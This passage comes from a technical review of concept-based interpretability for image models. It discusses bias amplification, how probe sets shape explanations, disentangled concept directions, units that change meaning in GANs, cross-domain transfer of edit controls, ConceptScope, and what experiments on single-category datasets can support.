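Bias amplification is the accuracy of predicting gender from the classifier's outputs minus the accuracy of predicting it from true labels, with enough random errors added to the labels to match the classifier's performance. Balancing the data hardly changed it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlabeled features cause the amplification. For example, if children often appear in cooking pictures, a classifier may associate children with cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the classifier will predict cooking too often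 for women even if the cooking pictures are balanced.

The amplification figures may be too high, because the second network received the classifier's raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. Raw scores carry more information, so some gap would probably appear without any bias. But a controlled experiment in *DPA* (2024) supports the general point. It used 288 pictures for each combination of man or woman and sink or no sink, and planted a one-pixel cue in them. A classifier could pick up a bias from the pixel even though the labels were perfectly balanced.

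Matched pairs, like the ones Astolfi and colleagues made, control for unlabeled features only if the edit changes nothing but the intended attribute. An image-editing model may have learned the same correlations the researcher wants to avoid. If the model adds wrinkles whenever it adds glasses, the two attributes will agree in every pair, which is worse than 80% agreement.

A third option is to test the probe only on the rare combinations, such as smiles without lipstick. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a score:

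$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on rare combinations}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples}}\right|$$

The lipstick probe scores 1, the worst value in this example. If a probe is 60% accurate where a clean one is 90% accurate, the score is 0.33. Outside artificial data, it's hard to know how accurate a clean probe would be. The rare groups are also small, and mislabeled pictures can make up much of them. With 50 pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. The test also covers only the attributes that the researcher thought to cross with the target.

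Researchers can also correct the directions after fitting them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, extend the idea behind InterFaceGAN's projection to all 40 CelebA attributes at once. They refit the directions with a penalty for not being perpendicular:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

Each row of $C$ is one attribute's direction, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosines between directions and equals $I$ when they are all perpendicular. A very large $\alpha$ makes the directions perpendicular but inaccurate.

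Erogullari and colleagues tested the directions in a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a photograph and rebuilds it. The ordinary "necktie" direction also added mustaches and eyeglasses, while the corrected one added the necktie with much less change to anything else. The evidence for this is example pictures, but they also ran a more controlled test on a classifier. They stamped a date on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box more often where there was a date. Removing the ordinary date direction made the classifier much less accurate on clean pictures, while removing the corrected one did little harm.

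Perpendicular directions aren't always the right goal. In CelebA, the directions for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth are close together, and a real smile does raise the cheeks and often parts the lips. A "smile" direction perpendicular to the other two may not describe a natural smile.

### Two probe sets, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two probe sets to explain the same network, which classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), both have labels for objects and their parts.

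The first method predicts the network's output from the objects in each picture. For "hockey arena", the main objects were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when the method used the ADE20k dataset, but a plaything and a road when it used Pascal. For "cornfield", the objects found with Pascal included a tire and a dog.

The second method matched units to objects by overlap, as GAN Dissection does. Of the 123 units that received a label from both ADE20k and Pascal, about half received very different ones (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Units that respond to both concepts explain few of these differences, because only 7 of the 69 passed the matching threshold for both labels.

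The third method fitted concept directions for 32 common concepts. Directions from both sets detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1. Some of this difference could be noise, since a probe with 512 weights can vary a lot between samples. Comparing directions fitted to two halves of the same set would show how much.

The two probe sets contain quite different pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe sets that resemble the training data. They suggest checking the resemblance by retraining only the network's last layer on the probe set to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation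 that uses only named objects has less information than this layer, so they treat these figures as upper limits on how many predictions it could match.

Their second finding is that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. They measured this with average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a set of bird pictures, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts used to explain it ranged from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors. The network is therefore unlikely to recognize bathrooms by first recognizing screen doors.

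The comparison favors the scene classes, however. The scene scores come from a network trained to classify scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on features learned for another task. A network trained on the concepts might have learned them much better.

The third finding comes from a study with 125 people, who marked the concepts they saw in a picture and guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

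| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Of the participants, 82% preferred lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people can use at most about 32. This limit is based mainly on preference, because nobody had to work with 64 concepts, and guesses were about as accurate with 32 as with 8. The participants also had little machine learning experience, and a developer looking for a fault might tolerate a longer list.

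The study covers only classifiers, but results should depend on the probe set in generators too, because researchers fit the probes in the same way. A generator that starts from noise can produce its own probe set, which avoids much of the problem. An image-to-image model needs input pictures that someone has to choose, and no small set resembles everything a general-purpose editor was trained on.

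The finding about difficult concepts is less relevant to generators because it casts doubt on the assumption that a classifier infers "bedroom" from "bed", and most generators don't infer a class. An intervention can show that a direction produces beds even if beds are hard to detect, although measuring the effect still requires a reliable detector. The limit on how many concepts people can use applies to any long list of concepts, including the active features of a sparse autoencoder, but not to tests of one attribute at a time.

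### What the negative pictures and positions add

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that, for a skin cancer classifier, the choice of negative pictures (those without the attribute) can substantially change what a concept direction means. A "Gothic" direction fitted against photographs of kitchens, for example, would mostly capture the difference between churches and kitchens. Single-category sets avoid this problem by default.

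A concept direction can depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they control every object's color, shape, texture and place. They could fit a direction from pictures with stripes on the left that meant "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. A smile direction fitted to whole activation maps of aligned faces may therefore fail when the face is in a corner of a group photograph.

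### Units that change meaning

A unit's meaning can also depend on what the model is generating. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a GAN trained on many kinds of scenes receives random noise and the number of a cluster, which is a group of similar pictures that the system finds during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues dissected the generator separately for 20 clusters. In a layer of 1,024 units, 663 changed concept between clusters, compared with 562 in an ordinary class-conditioned GAN, which receives a scene label instead. Some units drew people in one cluster and trees in another, while units for water and sky often kept their meaning.

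The counts are probably too high. A match required an overlap (IoU) of only 0.04, so small differences between samples could change a unit's best label. If chance gave a unit the wrong label in 5% of conditions, 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of units would get at least one wrong label in 20 conditions, which is close to the 65% observed. Dissecting the same cluster twice with different random samples would show how many changes are noise. The units that switch from people to trees are better evidence of real change, since people and trees look so different.

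A "door" unit will look more stable in a generator that produces only churches than it might in one that also produces kitchens and faces, because the category never changes. Researchers who study an all-purpose editor therefore can't assume that a unit found using portraits has the same role in a picture of a dog.

### From faces to dogs and churches

He et al. edited faces, dogs and churches with CASL and concluded that its latent space contains "transferable" concept directions. But they used a separate diffusion model for each category, so they did not transfer any direction from one category to another. The method worked on three categories, but a sparse autoencoder fitted to the face model gives no information about features in the church model. Testing transfer would require finding a direction with one category and using it on another.

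In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) took a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ faces and continued its training on other pictures, such as painted portraits or dogs. They then applied controls found in the original generator, unchanged, to the new one.

Controls for bangs, smile, gaze, pose, age and gender kept working when carried over from a generator of face photographs to one of painted portraits. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues also searched both generators for channels that act on one region of the face. Of 260 such channels in the photograph generator, 96 (37%) acted on the same region in the portrait generator, and none had moved to a different region.

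The results for dogs were more mixed. Controls for pose, big eyes and black hair still worked, with the hair color control changing fur color. The control for hair length changed the length of the dogs' ears, and 13 of the 62 hair channels now acted on the ears. Controls for glasses, lipstick and beards did nothing, though they worked again after the dog generator was retrained on faces. The correspondence between faces and churches was weaker still.

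A direction found in one category can still have an effect in another, even when its label doesn't describe that effect. For example, a researcher who saw only the label "hair length" would be wrong about what the direction does to a dog.

The dog generator also inherited its channels from the face generator. When Wu, Nitzan and colleagues compared two generators trained separately on the same faces, far fewer channels matched. A channel number, or a direction written in terms of channels, therefore can't simply be copied between separately trained models. The two generators may still represent faces in the same way, because channel numbering is arbitrary and the same information could be in other channels.

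*StyleDomain* (2022) reports similar results for directions that change a picture's whole style. Judged by looking at examples, these directions transferred successfully between generators fine-tuned for moderately similar kinds of pictures, and with "reasonable" quality between generators fine-tuned for dissimilar kinds.

An editor such as FLUX.2 handles all these categories with one set of weights, so a direct test would be easier. A researcher could fit a smile direction to human portraits, apply it to dogs, statues and cartoons, and compare it with a direction fitted to each of those categories. If the portrait direction worked nearly as well as the category's own direction and much better than a random one, the editor would have a smile feature that isn't limited to human faces.

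### Attributes without a label or a name

CelebA has no labels for the direction of the light, the angle of the head or a frown. An edit that also turned the head would count as clean unless the turn changed one of the 40 attribute scores. The "not smiling" group combines neutral, sad and angry faces, so a smile direction fitted against it depends partly on the mix of the three.

A longer list of concepts would help, but there may be no complete list for pictures. Unlike text, which is already divided into words, a picture has no agreed set of parts. Photographers and makeup artists have terms for effects that most people can see but not name, and even their vocabularies cover only part of what a picture contains. An image model might rely on regularities that no profession has named, so no probe set would have labels for them.

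Even when an unsupervised method finds a feature, people may dismiss it as uninterpretable because it has no familiar name. The unit that Bau and colleagues found for the white bars of letterboxed pictures was an easy case, since a short phrase describes it. The lack of a name matters most for claims about how a model works as a whole. If the goal is only to find out whether an editor preserves a smile, having no word for some quality of light is a problem mainly when that quality changes along with the smile.

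### Measuring the bias in a picture set

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) look for correlated concepts without needing a label for each one. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and have GPT-4o name the features. For each class, they sort the features into target concepts that identify the class, context concepts that merely appear with it, and bias concepts, which are unusually strong context concepts. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and only 15% are underwater, so the beach is a bias concept.

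To separate targets from context, ConceptScope hides a concept's area of the picture, then shows only that area, and measures how well CLIP matches each version to the class name:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(\text{full picture})}{P(\text{without concept})} + \frac{P(\text{only concept})}{P(\text{full picture})}\right)$$

The published score averages each ratio over all the pictures in the class. Suppose the full picture scores 0.30 for "sea turtle". If it scores 0.20 without the shell and the shell alone scores 0.27, then $A$ is (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2. If the picture scores 0.29 without the beach and the beach alone scores 0.12, $A$ is about 0.72, so the shell is more likely to count as a target.

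Single features detected CelebA's attributes with an average F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for captions from a vision-language model. In a test of known biases, Choi and Lim checked whether the ten pictures most strongly associated with a bias showed it. ConceptScope and two earlier methods all scored 100% on CelebA. On NICO++, a harder set, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74%, while the best earlier method scored 60% to 67%.

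ConceptScope also sorts test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts are strong or weak. This finds unusual combinations, such as a turtle away from the beach, without background labels. Across 34 image classifiers, accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and lowest when both were weak.

To apply ConceptScope to a single-category set, a researcher could treat "smiling" and "not smiling" as the classes. But ConceptScope flags a bias by comparing a concept's strength with that of other context concepts in the same class, so it might flag hair in both groups because nearly every portrait has it. The difference in a concept's strength between the two groups would be more useful. ConceptScope is also limited to what CLIP represents. Its F1 score was only 0.55 for emotions and 0.57 for textures, so it could easily miss a correlation between smiling and some subtle expression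 or skin texture.

### The case for narrow sets

Despite these limits, a single-category set is a sensible place to start. The pictures are all of one kind, so a unit is less likely to change meaning during an experiment. Labeling is also easier because one list of attributes applies to every picture.

Failures are also easier to notice in faces. Most people can see when a smile edit has turned a portrait into a different person, but they might miss an unwanted change to a cluttered street. And if a method can't isolate a smile in cropped, aligned faces, it probably won't do better in group photographs. Success on aligned faces is less informative than failure, because alignment makes the task easier.

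The table shows what results from single-category sets can support, assuming the experiments included the relevant controls.

| Conclusion | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A layer contains readable information about an attribute in pictures like those in the set | Yes | Balanced tests and pixel baselines can rule out the main alternatives |
| Shifting activations along a direction changes the attribute in that model | Yes | The intervention tests this directly, with random directions as a control |
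| A method works on several categories | Yes, for the categories tested | It can succeed separately in each model |
| A direction changes only the named attribute | Weak | Attributes without labels can change unnoticed |
| The model uses the direction to preserve an attribute of the input | Weak | Removing the direction may also remove correlated features |
| Controls carry over to a model fine-tuned on another category | Weak | Some do, but mostly between similar categories, and their effects can change |
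| A unit has the same meaning in every kind of picture | None | The category never changes within the set |
| Separately trained face and dog models share a smile feature | None | Each model has its own activations, and success in both doesn't connect them |
| A general-purpose editor represents smiles as a face generator does | None | The editor has different weights, training pictures and often a different architecture |
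| The labeled attributes cover everything the model represents | None | A supervised search can't find a concept that has no label |
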